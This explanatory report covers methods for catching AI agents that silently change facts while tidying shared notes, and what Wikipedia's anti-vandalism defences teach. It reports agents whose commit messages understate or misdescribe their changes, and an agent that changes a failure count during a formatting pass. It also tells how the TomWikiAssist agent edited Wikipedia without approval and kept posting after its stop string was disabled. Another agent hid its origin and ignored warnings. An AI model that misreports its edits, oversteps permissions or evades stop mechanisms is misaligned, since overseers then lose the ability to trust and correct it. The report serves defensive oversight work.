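Git's diff of the tidy-up shows every change, but it marks a line as changed whether the agent added a bullet or altered a failure count. A useful check has to filter out the harmless differences and keep the harmful one. To compare the main methods, suppose the page contained 42 numerals both before and after the tidy-up, and only one of them differs.

### Comparing words instead of lines

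*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, splits the comparison of two versions into three steps. Segmentation cuts each version into units, such as sentences. Alignment matches each old unit with its new counterpart, if it has one. Differencing then finds the words that changed within each pair. Git's ordinary diff uses lines as its units and pairs only identical lines that come in the same order, so adding a bullet to a line breaks its match.

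The command `git diff --word-diff` splits the changed lines at spaces and compares the words, so a moved line break makes no difference. For the altered line it prints:

```
[-4-]{+* 2+} of 20 samples failed.
```

That is easier to read, but the output also includes all the other bullets the agent added. A short script can remove those by stripping bullets, heading marks and line breaks from both versions before comparing the words. If an agent has only reformatted a page, no difference should remain. Here the change from 4 to 2 remains. This check suits tidy-ups very well because it takes very little computation and needs no language model.

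A diff works less well once the agent also moves or rewords text. Git can colour moved lines, but only if they are otherwise unchanged, so a line that moves and gains a bullet appears as a deletion in one place and an addition in another. Lan and colleagues note that string matching often misses moved text and paraphrases. Newer methods use a language model to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then pair the sentences whose vectors are closest. These methods would probably pair the two versions of the count even if it had moved, and a word diff could then pick out the changed digit. However, a wrong pairing causes errors in later steps.

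A more ambitious approach marks the words that differ in meaning without pairing sentences first. A method called DiffAlign gives each word *a* in one text a score:

difference(*a*) = 1 − max cos(*a*, *b*)

Here *b* runs through all the words of the other text, and cos measures how similar the two words' vectors are in context. A word with no close counterpart gets a high score. In *SwissGov-RSD*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) tested this method and several language models on 224 Swiss government web pages, comparing the English versions with the German, French and Italian ones. Agreement with human annotators was much lower than on artificial test texts, by up to 78 points on a 100-point correlation scale. Agreement among the annotators themselves was only 44 to 65 points.

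Two versions of one English page are easier to compare than texts in two languages, and the models in that test are now old. But DiffAlign's formula could miss a change to the failure count. A new "2" needs only one close match anywhere in the old page, and the "2" in another test's "2 of 20" might be that match.

### Comparing numbers, names and quotations

On a page of test results, many of the facts are numbers, dates, names and quotations. A program can extract these from both versions and compare the lists. Whether it notices the altered count depends on how it compares them:

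| What the program compares | Before | After | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many numerals there are | 42 | 42 | No |
| Which values appear at all | 2, 4, 20 and others | The same values | No |
| How often each value appears | 4 five times, 2 three times | 4 four times, 2 four times | Yes |
| Each value with the words beside it | "4 of 20 samples failed" | "2 of 20 samples failed" | Yes, with the line |

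The second comparison fails because other lines on the page also contain a 2 and a 4. The third would fail if the agent swapped the counts of two tests, since each value would still appear as often as before. The fourth might fail if both lines read "samples failed", unless the program also records which test each line describes.

Quotations are the easiest to check, because every quoted passage in the old version should appear word for word in the new one. Dates first need a common format, or the program will treat "3 June 2026" and "2026-06-03" as different. Finding names requires a list of them or a model that recognises them.

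None of these methods detects a change in meaning made with ordinary words. The numerals stay the same when "4 of 20 samples failed" becomes "4 of 20 samples passed", or when "roughly 1.5 percent" becomes "exactly 1.5 percent".

### Parsing a page into fields

Field comparison links each value to what it measures. A parser, a program that turns text into structured data, would read the line as a record with the fields "test", "samples tested", "samples failed" and "source". After the tidy-up, only "samples failed" has changed, from 4 to 2. The order of the tests and the use of bullets don't affect the comparison. If the values for two tests are swapped, two fields show as changed.

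The parser-based scores in DELEGATE-52, the test of repeated editing by Laban and colleagues, work this way. Because writing a parser for each of 52 fields of work took effort, the researchers also checked whether general-purpose measures could replace them. They took 9,851 edited documents and compared the parser-based scores with those from five kinds of measure:

- the number of characters that differ (Levenshtein ratio)
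- the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order (ROUGE-L)
- the similarity of vectors for whole documents
- the similarity of vectors for individual words (BERTScore)
- a language model's rating of how closely the meanings match, from 0 to 100

Many of the documents were easy to score because the model had returned far too little text. For the roughly 4,600 harder documents, whose lengths were within 20% of the original's, the best measure was GPT 5.4 as a judge. Its rank correlation with the parser-based ranking was 0.474, so it explained about 22% of the variance in that ranking. Over the whole sample, its correlation was 0.634, or about 40% of the variance.

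Character and word overlap gave low scores to documents that had changed only on the surface, while document vectors and model judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The altered failure count is a serious error that leaves the document looking right, because it changes one character on a long page.

These results are a good reason not to rely on a single similarity score per page to flag changed meaning. They don't show that models are poor at spotting a wrong number, because the judge had to grade a whole document and was measured against the researchers' own weighting of its parts rather than human opinion. The researchers called the judge too expensive for their benchmark at about $4 per 1,000 ratings, but a team checking a batch of 500 wiki edits would pay only about $2.

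Parsers miss changes to anything they don't extract. If a page says that the samples failed "only in the humid room" and the parser has no field for conditions, the agent can delete those words without triggering an alarm. Laban and colleagues tested their parsers by removing known parts of a document and checking that the score fell in proportion. Before relying on a parser, a team can test it the same way by altering counts and removing caveats.

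### Checking whether the message accounts for the diff

After a silent rewrite, the commit message does not match the diff. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in 23,247 software changes proposed by five agents and found serious ones in 406 (1.7%). The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

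They also classified 432 changes whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed something that the agent hadn't done. In 22.0%, it understated the scope of the change, which is closer to a silent rewrite. Understatement was the most common problem, at 40.5%, in refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, much like tidying a page.

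Their detector combines three scores between 0 and 1:

*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

"Scope" measures whether the description is long enough for the size of the change. "File type" measures whether the agent edited the kinds of file it mentions, and "task type" measures whether the wording suits the kind of task. The detector flags anything that scores below 0.61. On 600 hand-labelled cases, 74.2% of its flags were correct, and it found 54.8% of the clear mismatches.

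It would miss the altered count. Even if "improve formatting" scored 0 for scope because it is so short, it could score 1 on the other two measures. The total would be 0.7, above the threshold.

A language model can compare a commit message with the changed lines. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewrote the messages of real commits so that they no longer matched, then asked six open models to judge 52,127 original and rewritten pairs. On average, the models detected 63.8% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged about 14% of the accurate messages. The paper's summary gives the detection rate as 85.95%, but its totals and results by type fit only the lower figure. The best model overall, gpt-oss-20B, detected 81% of the messages that left out a significant change, but only 52% of those that gave a false purpose.

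A low base rate would make these flags unreliable, as it does for detectors of agent commits. With the 1.7% base rate that Gong and colleagues found and gpt-oss-20B's overall error rates, only about one flag in nine would be correct. Newer models should do better, but the omitted change in the example is much smaller than the ones in this test.

A fixed rule is more dependable. If a commit is labelled as formatting only, a program can block it when any number, date, name or quotation has changed. This rule would have stopped the tidy-up, but it requires the team to agree on a few standard commit labels, and an agent could avoid the check by choosing a vaguer label such as "update".

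### Checking statements against their sources

All the methods so far compare one version of the page with another, so they can show that the count changed but not which count is right. Checking the lab sheet can show which one is, provided nobody has altered the sheet. A program follows the link beside the line, finds a 4 on the sheet and a 2 on the page, and reports the contradiction. For sources in ordinary prose, a language model has to make the comparison.

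Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well models do this with medical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes on recorded consultations. One note in each pair was correct, and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. A model read the transcript of the consultation and scored both notes. Its accuracy was the share of pairs in which it scored the flawed note lower, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of the judge reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note had added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

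This suggests that the judges would be fairly good at catching a change to the failure count but poor at catching a deleted caveat, probably because a judge who reads a note statement by statement has nothing to check where a statement is missing. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic tuning of the instructions did not make the judges usable for finding omissions.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts that the transcript establishes and then checked whether the note contained each one. A version of this method with separate steps detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct notes. A version that used a single request cost about a tenth as much per note, detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial note-taking products, points out that neither version is better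 in every respect. The stepwise version identifies the missing fact and its importance, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it.

Both methods failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, as 32% of the facts in the correct notes did. On a wiki page, deleting the count "4 of 20" from the results could go undetected if the count remains in the summary. If the count in the results is altered instead, repetition helps, because the summary then contradicts the results and a program can compare the two.

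### A second model as reader

Many teams will ask another model to read the old and new pages and say what changed. This used to work badly for deletions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers missing, and asked for the missing parts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 out of 100 on average, but no model scored above 40 on software changes. Three models that were also asked to find inserted lines scored at least 86 on that task. Scores were lower when fewer lines were missing, and careful edits usually remove only a few.

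Those models are old now, but the remedy is still useful. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, and a diff likewise marks every deleted line. The team should therefore give the reviewing model the diff instead of two full pages, and use the model only to judge whether a difference matters, which ordinary software can't do.

Two systems that track changing documents take a similar approach. *HoH* (2025) detects factual changes between snapshots of Wikipedia. An earlier method based on a character-level diff reached only 20.85% accuracy because it treated all changes alike, and a model trained to read word-level diffs did better. *VersionRAG* (2025), a system for searching documents that exist in several versions, compares consecutive versions line by line and uses a model to describe each difference in plain language. For the tidy-up, one description might read "The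 number of failed samples changed from 4 to 2." A reviewer would notice that at once, but the model might instead summarize all 180 lines as "converted paragraphs to lists".

Narrow questions reduce that risk. Each question can give the model one pair of matching sentences and ask whether either allows a situation that the other rules out. This also removes the kind of nearby rewording that distracted the judges in Kaliutau's experiment.

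Even an accurate alarm shows only that something changed. Each method would raise the same alarm for some legitimate edits:

| Method | Alarm for the altered count? | Legitimate edit with the same alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary line diff | No, it lists all 180 lines alike | Any reformatting |
| Word diff with formatting removed | Yes | A corrected spelling mistake |
| Numbers with neighbouring words | Yes | "4" rewritten as "four" |
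| Fields | Yes | A new count after a retest |
| One similarity score per page | Almost certainly not | A thorough rewording that keeps every claim |
| Message against diff | Only if the model notices the digit | A small correction made during a tidy-up |
| Page against lab sheet | Yes, and it gives the right value | A retest whose sheet nobody has linked yet |
| Second model reading the diff | Probably, if it answers line by line | An ambiguous but harmless paraphrase |

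It makes sense to run the quick, exact checks on every commit and use models only on the lines those checks leave unresolved. For a page of test results, comparing fields and then opening the linked sheet would settle most cases. For a page of design decisions in prose, the team has to rely more on models and will miss more changes in meaning.

### Slow drift and a fixed baseline

A check that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual change. Suppose an alarm goes off when an edit changes more than 5% of a page's words. Ten edits that each change a different 2% never trigger it, although together they change 20% of the page. Meaning can drift the same way:

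1. 4 of 20 samples failed.
2. About a fifth of the samples failed.
3. Some of the samples failed.
4. Some of the samples had problems.
5. A few samples had minor problems.

A busy reviewer might accept each step as a paraphrase. Nobody would accept the last line as a paraphrase of the first.

The remedy is to also compare the current page with a fixed baseline, which should be the last version that a person checked against the sources. The team can mark that commit with a Git tag, which stays on the commit as the page changes, and run the same checks between the tagged version and the current one. An agent must not be able to move the tag, or it could make its own edits the new baseline.

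Legitimate updates also accumulate in this comparison. After three months, it may list forty well-known corrections and one change that nobody knows about. The list stays manageable if a program removes each change that has an approved correction on record and somebody periodically rechecks the page and moves the tag.

The baseline can also be wrong. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Some notes had turned a doctor's guess into a firm diagnosis, and comparing later versions with such a note would preserve the error.

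Gradual drift in meaning is probably a smaller danger than sudden large failures, which caused most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 and should show up in a comparison with the previous version. But DELEGATE-52 relied on parsers, which are likely better at detecting a wrong quantity than a slightly vaguer sentence, so it may have undercounted drift.

### Formats that prevent silent changes

A team can also store its notes in a form that makes a silent rewrite hard to carry out or easy to detect.

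In an append-only file, writers may add entries at the end but never change earlier ones. An edit follows this rule if the new file begins with an exact copy of the old one. Counting deleted lines is not enough, because an agent could insert "Draft, ignore the following" above an old entry without deleting anything. The rule suits logs, decisions and test results, but works poorly for overview pages, where readers want the current state rather than its whole history.

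A locked source folder protects the lab sheets themselves. Karpathy's pattern includes an instruction not to change the raw sources, but the model can fail to follow it. Before accepting a commit, the server can run a program that compares each existing source file's Git ID with its previous ID and rejects the commit if any differ. This check still allows new files to be added.

Targeted edit commands let an agent replace only a passage that it names. Their effect on accuracy in large reorganisations is unproven, but they make individual changes easier to review. If the agent's log contains the command to replace "4 of 20" with "2 of 20", a reviewer can see that change by itself instead of among 180 lines.

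Superseding entries allow corrections without erasing what they correct. If a retest finds five failures, the writer leaves entry 31, with its count of 4, as it is and adds a new one:

```
entry: 58
value: 5 of 20 samples failed
source: sheet 9
supersedes: 31
```

### Notes that carry a source and a status

Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, built an agent memory on this principle. Every value has a link to the observation behind it, a status, and a link to the value it replaced. The agent normally sees only the current value, and the older ones stay in the store. When new information arrives, a model chooses one of a few fixed operations. Applied to the failure count, the main ones would work like this:

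| Operation | Event | Current count | The other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | A retest gives 5 | 5 | 4, marked superseded |
| Reject | A recount gives 5 and shows that 4 was a mistake | 5 | 4, marked contradicted |
| Contest | A second sheet gives 2, and nothing shows which is right | 4, marked contested | 2, kept as an alternative |
| Resolve | A later check confirms the 2 | 2 | 4, marked contradicted |
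| Revoke | Somebody withdraws the 5 from the retest | 4 | 5, marked revoked |

To test whether the design can undo mistakes, Qin and Lu used 140 cases in which the memory first received an object's location and then a wrong update. A later message called the update an error but did not repeat the original location. The system restored the right location in every case, but in none when the researchers made it overwrite old values. When the model instead had to search a plain archive of all the messages and put them in order, it answered correctly in 97.9% of cases if the retraction came immediately and in 92.0% if it came after 32 unrelated events.

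Another memory system, Graphiti, kept the original location in every case but never restored it, because it had no operation for making an old value current again. With Git, anyone can restore the old line, but the current page points to it only if there is a link from entry 58 to entry 31.

When two reports gave conflicting locations, the system recorded both every time without picking one. After a later check resolved the conflict, it answered correctly in 97.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% for the plain archive.

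It did much worse on ordinary conversation, where people mention new facts in passing. In one case a figure rose from $350,000 to $400,000 in a remark about looking forward to owning a home, and the small model that extracted facts recorded neither amount. The system answered 52.6% of questions about updated facts correctly when it used only the stored values, compared with 69.2% when it searched the original messages. A larger extraction model raised the 52.6% to 61.5%. Even then the system filed 20,141 facts under 18,050 separate headings, so it rarely recognised that a new fact replaced an old one. The method therefore suits a page with one entry per test better than a page of prose.

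The format also does not detect errors by itself. In the retraction test, the wrong update looked like a legitimate one when it arrived, and the system accepted it. If an agent adds an entry that wrongly changes the count to 2, the old count survives and the change is visible, but the page now gives the wrong number as current. Because the entry's source field links to the sheet, a program can easily open the sheet and reject the entry unless the counts match.

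## What Wikipedia's defence against vandalism teaches

Few teams have run checks like these for long on notes that agents edit, but Wikipedia's volunteers have repaired bad edits for more than two decades and on a much larger scale. Non-bot accounts made about 4.5 million edits a month to English Wikipedia in 2025, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*. Most of the volunteers' tools target vandalism, meaning deliberately disruptive edits such as insults or nonsense. An agent that changes "4 of 20" to "2 of 20" during a tidy-up usually doesn't intend to disrupt, and its edit doesn't look like vandalism.

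### Layers that act at different times

Every Wikipedia page has a public history, and anyone can compare two versions or restore an old one. Volunteers have added several layers of review on top of it. If the team's page of test results were a Wikipedia article, they would probably do this with the altered count:

| Layer | How it works | Chance of noticing "2 of 20" |
|---|---|---|
| Edit filter | Software compares an edit with known patterns before saving it | None, unless a pattern covers changed numbers |
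| Automatic revert | A bot scores the saved edit and may undo it within seconds | Very small |
| Recent-changes patrol | Volunteers work through a running list of the latest edits | Small, since a patroller may know nothing about the tests |
| Watchlist | An editor who follows the page sees each change to it | Fair, if the editor remembers the count or opens the lab sheet |
| Ordinary reading | Somebody comes across the error by chance | Depends on who reads the page |

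Watchlists are the layer most worth copying, because the person who sees the change already knows the subject.

Wikipedia also restricts who can edit some pages. Only accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits can edit a semi-protected page. The next level of protection requires 30 days and 500 edits. The edit counts are useful barriers only if edits take effort. An agent working through a batch of fifty sources could make 500 edits in one run, so only the waiting period would slow it down.

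On pages with "pending changes" protection, English Wikipedia holds edits by new and unregistered users until an experienced editor accepts them. Until then, readers without an account see the last accepted version. German Wikipedia does this for nearly all its articles. A team can get the same effect in Git by having agents commit to a separate branch while everyone reads the main one. But Wikipedia asks reviewers of pending changes to look mainly for obvious problems, such as vandalism and libel, and doesn't expect them to verify each fact. A reviewer working to that standard would probably accept the tidy-up.

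Bots have edited Wikipedia since 2002, under stricter rules than people. An operator has to describe the bot's task and get approval before starting, then run the bot under its own account and supervise it. Administrators can block that account if the bot misbehaves.

### How ClueBot NG scores an edit

The best-known of these bots is ClueBot NG, which has reverted vandalism on English Wikipedia since 2010. Earlier bots relied on fixed rules and lists of forbidden words, and caught only about 5% to 10% of vandalism. ClueBot NG learned from a collection of edits that people had sorted into vandalism and constructive edits. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* describes how it handles a new edit:

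1. It looks up each added word in a table of how often that word occurred in the two groups. If 90 of the 100 example edits that added a word were vandalism, the word raises suspicion. A word that vandals rarely use lowers it. Another table does the same for pairs of words.
2. It scales these results, along with many other statistics about the edit, to numbers between 0 and 1.
3. A neural network combines the numbers into one score, also between 0 and 1. The network can learn that a suspicious word is harmless in some contexts, and it can catch vandalism that contains no known bad words.
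4. If the score is above a threshold, the bot prepares to revert the edit.

People choose a false-positive rate, the share of constructive edits that the bot may wrongly flag, and a program calculates the threshold from reviewed edits that the bot didn't see in training. If that set contains 10,000 constructive edits and the chosen rate is 0.1%, the bot may flag at most ten of them, so the program sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score among the constructive edits.

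The bot catches about 40% of vandalism at a rate of 0.1%, and caught about 55% at its old setting of 0.25%. The bot's page listed these figures in June 2024 but gives no date for the test behind them, so they may be much older. In early 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, began a new comparison of such bots, starting with smaller wikis. It estimated that scoring one week of edits to English Wikipedia, about 700,000, would take 35 hours.

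How many of the bot's alarms are right depends on how common bad edits are, as it does for detectors of agent commits. For a sense of the real rate, Potthast et al. (2010) found 2,391 cases of vandalism in a collection built for a detection contest. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *Competition Produces Vandalism Detection For Wikis* quotes the collection's total as 32,452 edits, which makes the rate 7.4%. This is what ClueBot NG's figures imply for 100,000 edits:

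| Bad edits | Caught at the 0.1% setting | Good edits flagged | Share of alarms that are right | Same share at the 0.25% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,400 | 2,960 | 93 | 97% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 95 | 95% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 99 | 80% | 69% |
| 100 | 40 | 100 | 29% | 18% |

If 5% of edits are bad, a bot can safely revert edits without asking anyone, because only about one alarm in twenty is false. If only 0.1% are bad, more than two in three alarms are false, and the same bot with the same settings should only flag edits for a person to review. A team that doesn't know how often its agents damage a page can't tell which situation it is in, but it can find out by checking a random sample of edits by hand.

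The 40% also applies only to vandalism like that in the training examples. The rate for the altered failure count would be close to zero, because "2" is one of the most common things an editor can add to a page.

A small team would struggle even to set the threshold. If a check raises no false alarms on 3,000 good edits, the team can be about 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. At 500 edits a batch, someone would first have to review six batches. The examples must also match the edits the check will later process. ClueBot NG's maintainers found that the program that collected its training edits produced slightly different data from the one that fed it live edits, and the bot worked much better after they fixed this and retrained it. A team that tunes a check on years of its colleagues' commits and then applies it to an agent's commits may have the same problem.

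### The bot's exceptions

ClueBot NG leaves some edits alone even when they score above the threshold. It doesn't revert anyone on its whitelist, or anyone who has made many edits and received few warnings. It also reverts the same user on the same page at most once a day, except on a special list of pages.

These exceptions prevent many false alarms on Wikipedia, where a long record of good edits is strong evidence that the next one will be good. They would be dangerous for shared notes because, as DELEGATE-52 showed, an agent's good record is weak evidence about its next edit. An agent working under a colleague's login would inherit that colleague's record, and the bot would let its edits through. An agent with its own account would soon earn the exemption too, because it makes so many edits.

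The once-a-day rule is more useful. On Wikipedia it keeps a bot from repeatedly reverting somebody who may be right. An agent whose edit is reverted might make it again, and two programs could keep undoing each other's work for hours. After the first revert, the software should leave the page alone and ask a person to decide.

ClueBot NG also has an off switch. Any administrator can stop it by changing one wiki page to "False", without going through its operators.

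### Newer models and what they count as an error

For wikis without a bot like this, the Wikimedia Foundation offers Automoderator, which scores each edit for "revert risk", the likelihood that editors will undo it. Automoderator reverts edits that score above a threshold chosen by the local community. According to a Foundation task page, one of its models covers 47 languages and the other doesn't depend on the language. In November 2025 the Foundation let wikis switch to the 47-language model, which it expected to revert more edits with fewer mistakes.

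The comparison from early 2026 gives a first test of that model. On 4,508 edits from one week on Simple English Wikipedia, Automoderator would have reverted about 580, while the volunteers' existing bot reverted about 32. Automoderator would have caught 87.5% of what the bot caught. But editors and bots together reverted only 509 edits that week, so Automoderator would have reverted at least 70 edits that nobody else did. The Foundation's staff doubted that editors had missed so many bad edits. They concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for this wiki, because they had estimated it on Indonesian Wikipedia. A threshold estimated on another team's notes would be no more reliable.

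The staff had expected an error rate of about 1%, but by the same measure the existing bot's rate was 6.2%. That figure isn't directly comparable with ClueBot NG's 0.1%, because it is the share of reverts that somebody later undoes, while ClueBot NG's is the share of good edits that the bot wrongly flags. In the example with 5% bad edits, 95 of ClueBot NG's 2,095 alarms are false, so its rate would be 4.5% by the staff's measure. The 6.2% is also based on only two undone reverts out of 32, and it probably misses some mistakes, because a newcomer whose good edit disappears may give up without complaining.

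A much higher false-positive rate can be reasonable if the software only suggests edits for a person to review. In an analysis for German Wikipedia, the Wikimedia Foundation chose a cut-off at which the model flags 15% of the edits that editors did not revert. If the software reverted flagged edits automatically, it would undo roughly one good edit in seven.

A classifier for Wikidata, Wikipedia's database of structured facts, shows how much work a ranked list of edits can save patrollers. When researchers built it, people made about 80,000 edits a day on Wikidata, and automated tools made another 200,000. The classifier caught 89% of vandalism while cutting the patrollers' workload by 98%, which would leave about 1,600 of the 80,000 human edits to check each day. However, it relied heavily on the characteristics of the user and only lightly on the edit itself. That works when most damage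 comes from strangers. In a knowledge base where one agent makes most of the edits, good and bad edits have the same author, so user characteristics no longer help distinguish them.

Another limit of revert-risk models is that they learn from past reverts. An error that nobody noticed counts as a good edit in the training data, so the models become good at finding the kinds of damage that editors already find.

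### What happens when the bot is down

Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used four outages of ClueBot NG, the fastest layer of Wikipedia's defence, as a natural experiment. The outages occurred in the first half of 2011 and lasted days or weeks. During them, the typical time to revert a bad edit nearly doubled. Editors eventually reverted about as many edits as usual, because patrollers and other tools took over the bot's work.

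The defence held because several groups were independently watching the same edits and could see that more damage was getting through. An encyclopedia with a single reviewer has no such backup. xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025, and a language model writes and maintains its entries. In August, DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that its pipeline for reviewing edits had halted without any announcement. A team that relies on one scheduled script to check its agents' commits should therefore have the script report each time it runs, so that somebody notices when the reports stop.

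The outage study covers edits that editors did revert in the end. It says little about false statements that they never recognised.

### Falsehoods that look right

In *Disinformation on the Web* (2016), Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec examined more than 20,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors had marked as hoaxes. Patrollers caught about nine in ten within an hour of first looking at them. About one in a hundred survived for more than a year, and some of these attracted many readers and links from other websites. The real share of survivors must be higher, because undiscovered hoaxes are not in the data.

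The researchers also showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax. People were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a program was right 86% of the time. People tended to trust articles that looked well made, while the program could also use the links from other articles and the creator's editing history. Agents are very good at making a page look well made, so appearance is a worse guide to their work than to a vandal's.

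Small false claims in real articles are more like a single altered number than wholly invented articles are. In 2008, the philosopher P. D. Magnus inserted such claims into Wikipedia's articles on philosophers and removed any that were left after 48 hours. Editors corrected only about a third to a half of them in that time. Magnus repeated the experiment 15 years later and got similar results. The samples were small, but they give a better estimate of how often an altered failure count would be corrected than any figure for vandalism does. Those articles had far more readers than most teams' notes, so errors in the notes may be corrected less often.

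The most elaborate known hoax is from Chinese Wikipedia. Over about ten years, an editor using the name Zhemao wrote more than 200 linked articles on medieval and early modern Russian history, much of it invented. The inventions included a huge silver mine at Kashin and wars between princes. The articles were long and detailed, and cited Russian books. Zhemao claimed to have studied Russian history in Moscow, and used several other accounts to support the story. Other editors gave Zhemao an award.

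In June 2022 the novelist Yifan, while researching a book, looked for the story of the mine in Russian sources and couldn't find it. People then checked the references and found that some of the cited pages or editions didn't exist. Zhemao apologised and admitted being unable to read the Russian and English originals. Zhemao had started the articles from machine translations and invented what was missing.

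The page histories recorded every edit, and people used them to find the other articles once they suspected Zhemao. But for ten years nobody had compared the claims with the cited books. Most readers of Chinese Wikipedia couldn't read the Russian sources. Similarly, a colleague who plans the next batch of tests may never open the lab sheet.

More recent evidence suggests that many ordinary errors survive in well-read articles too. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, ran an opinion piece headlined "AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles". That figure doesn't measure how serious the errors are, but these are the articles that editors have reviewed most carefully.

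An error can survive in copies after the original is corrected. In May 2005 somebody added false and defamatory claims to the Wikipedia article on the journalist John Seigenthaler, and they stayed until September. After Wikipedia corrected them, they remained for another three weeks on websites that took their text from Wikipedia. Similarly, an agent that has copied a wrong count into its own notes can keep using it after the source is corrected.

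### An agent with its own account

In the first week of March 2026, an AI agent began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and forecasting under a new account, TomWikiAssist, with nobody approving each change. It also created several new articles, and 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the list of them from the agent's blog: "Long Bets, Constitutional AI, Scalable Oversight. I chose them." The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the episode, judged the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review.

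On 6 March, the patrollers who look at every new article flagged the account's writing as machine-made. According to the news site ForkLog, a volunteer called SecretSpectre was the first to notice. When SecretSpectre asked, the account immediately admitted to being an AI agent. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act by itself. It put a notice on its user page taking responsibility for checking the accuracy and sources of what it added.

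One editor then posted a string of characters that makes Claude-based systems stop, and the agent stopped posting. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits Wikipedia as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for breaking the rule against unregistered bots, according to ForkLog. Gizmodo reports that the block was indefinite. The new articles also broke a guideline from 24 November 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, against using language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch."

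A blocked account can usually still edit its own talk page. Within a week, the editor who had blocked the agent asked on its talk page what the agent was for. The agent replied at length a day later and named a person as its operator. Another editor posted the stop string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent wrote a complaint about that editor's conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment. It then lost access to the talk page too and continued its complaints on its blog.

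The editor it had accused searched the public Git history of the agent's code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The commit history served as an audit trail, letting an outsider explain why a safeguard had failed. The block was more reliable than the string because it took effect on Wikipedia's own servers, whereas the string worked only as long as the operator's code let it through. A team should likewise be able to stop an agent without its cooperation, by withdrawing its access to the repository.

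The patrollers noticed the agent because it created new pages in a recognisable style. The Wikipedian concludes that it caused more drama on its talk page than damage to articles. An agent that only made small changes to existing pages would have avoided the patrol of new articles. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had edited a range of articles, ignored warnings and hidden its origin by connecting through home internet addresses. Wikipedia blocked that account as well. Nobody knows how many other agents have gone unnoticed. Some editors pointed out that rules against "bot-like editing" were written with fast, high-volume programs in mind, while an agent can edit at a human pace.

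### The new rule on model-written text

Lebleu proposed a stricter guideline, which editors approved by 40 votes to 2 on 20 March, according to Quartz. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) doesn't give the tally but describes overwhelming support among more than 40 editors. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a person can. One veteran editor found even the new rule too lenient. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lebleu told 404 Media that editors had long disagreed about AI but that the mood had shifted.

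Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models used to cover only articles written from scratch, but it now also prohibits using models to rewrite existing articles. Editors may still use a model for translation, under separate rules, and to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The stated reason for caution is that models can "change the meaning of the text such that it isn't supported" by the cited sources.

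Wikipedia has since added software to help enforce the rule. Since September 2026, its visual editor has warned people on English Wikipedia when they paste text containing hidden traces of a chatbot, and the warning reached all other languages in October. An edit filter has checked for possible AI-generated text since December 2025, and in September 2026 another began checking for citations that may come from a chatbot. These tools check for signs of chatbot use rather than errors, so they would not catch an agent that changes a single digit.

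A team that wants agents to maintain its wiki can't adopt the ban, but it can adopt the condition attached to the exception and treat any change of content during a tidy-up as a violation, whether a person or an agent made it.

### What a small team can and cannot copy

Wikipedia's strongest protection is the number of people who read it. English Wikipedia had about 7.6 billion page views a month in 2025, or roughly 1,700 for every non-bot edit. Even Simple English Wikipedia had about 430 views per edit. If five colleagues each open 20 pages a day, they generate 500 page views in a working week. If agents make 500 edits in the same week, there is only one view per edit. Since people keep returning to the same few pages, most edits would have no human reader.

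Agents may read the notes far more often than people do, but they are a poor substitute for human readers. An agent that opens the results page to plan the next tests needs the failure count and has little reason to doubt it. Several agents that run on the same model may also miss the same mistakes. Wikipedia's editors are more independent of each other. They know different things, and some go looking for mistakes because they disagree with what a page says, a motive that five colleagues who trust the same agent don't have.

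The team has an advantage over Wikipedia because it controls its writers. Wikipedia has to accept edits from strangers and sort them out afterwards. The team can limit each agent to certain pages and check its edits before anyone else reads them. The team also knows in advance which pages contain facts that others will act on.

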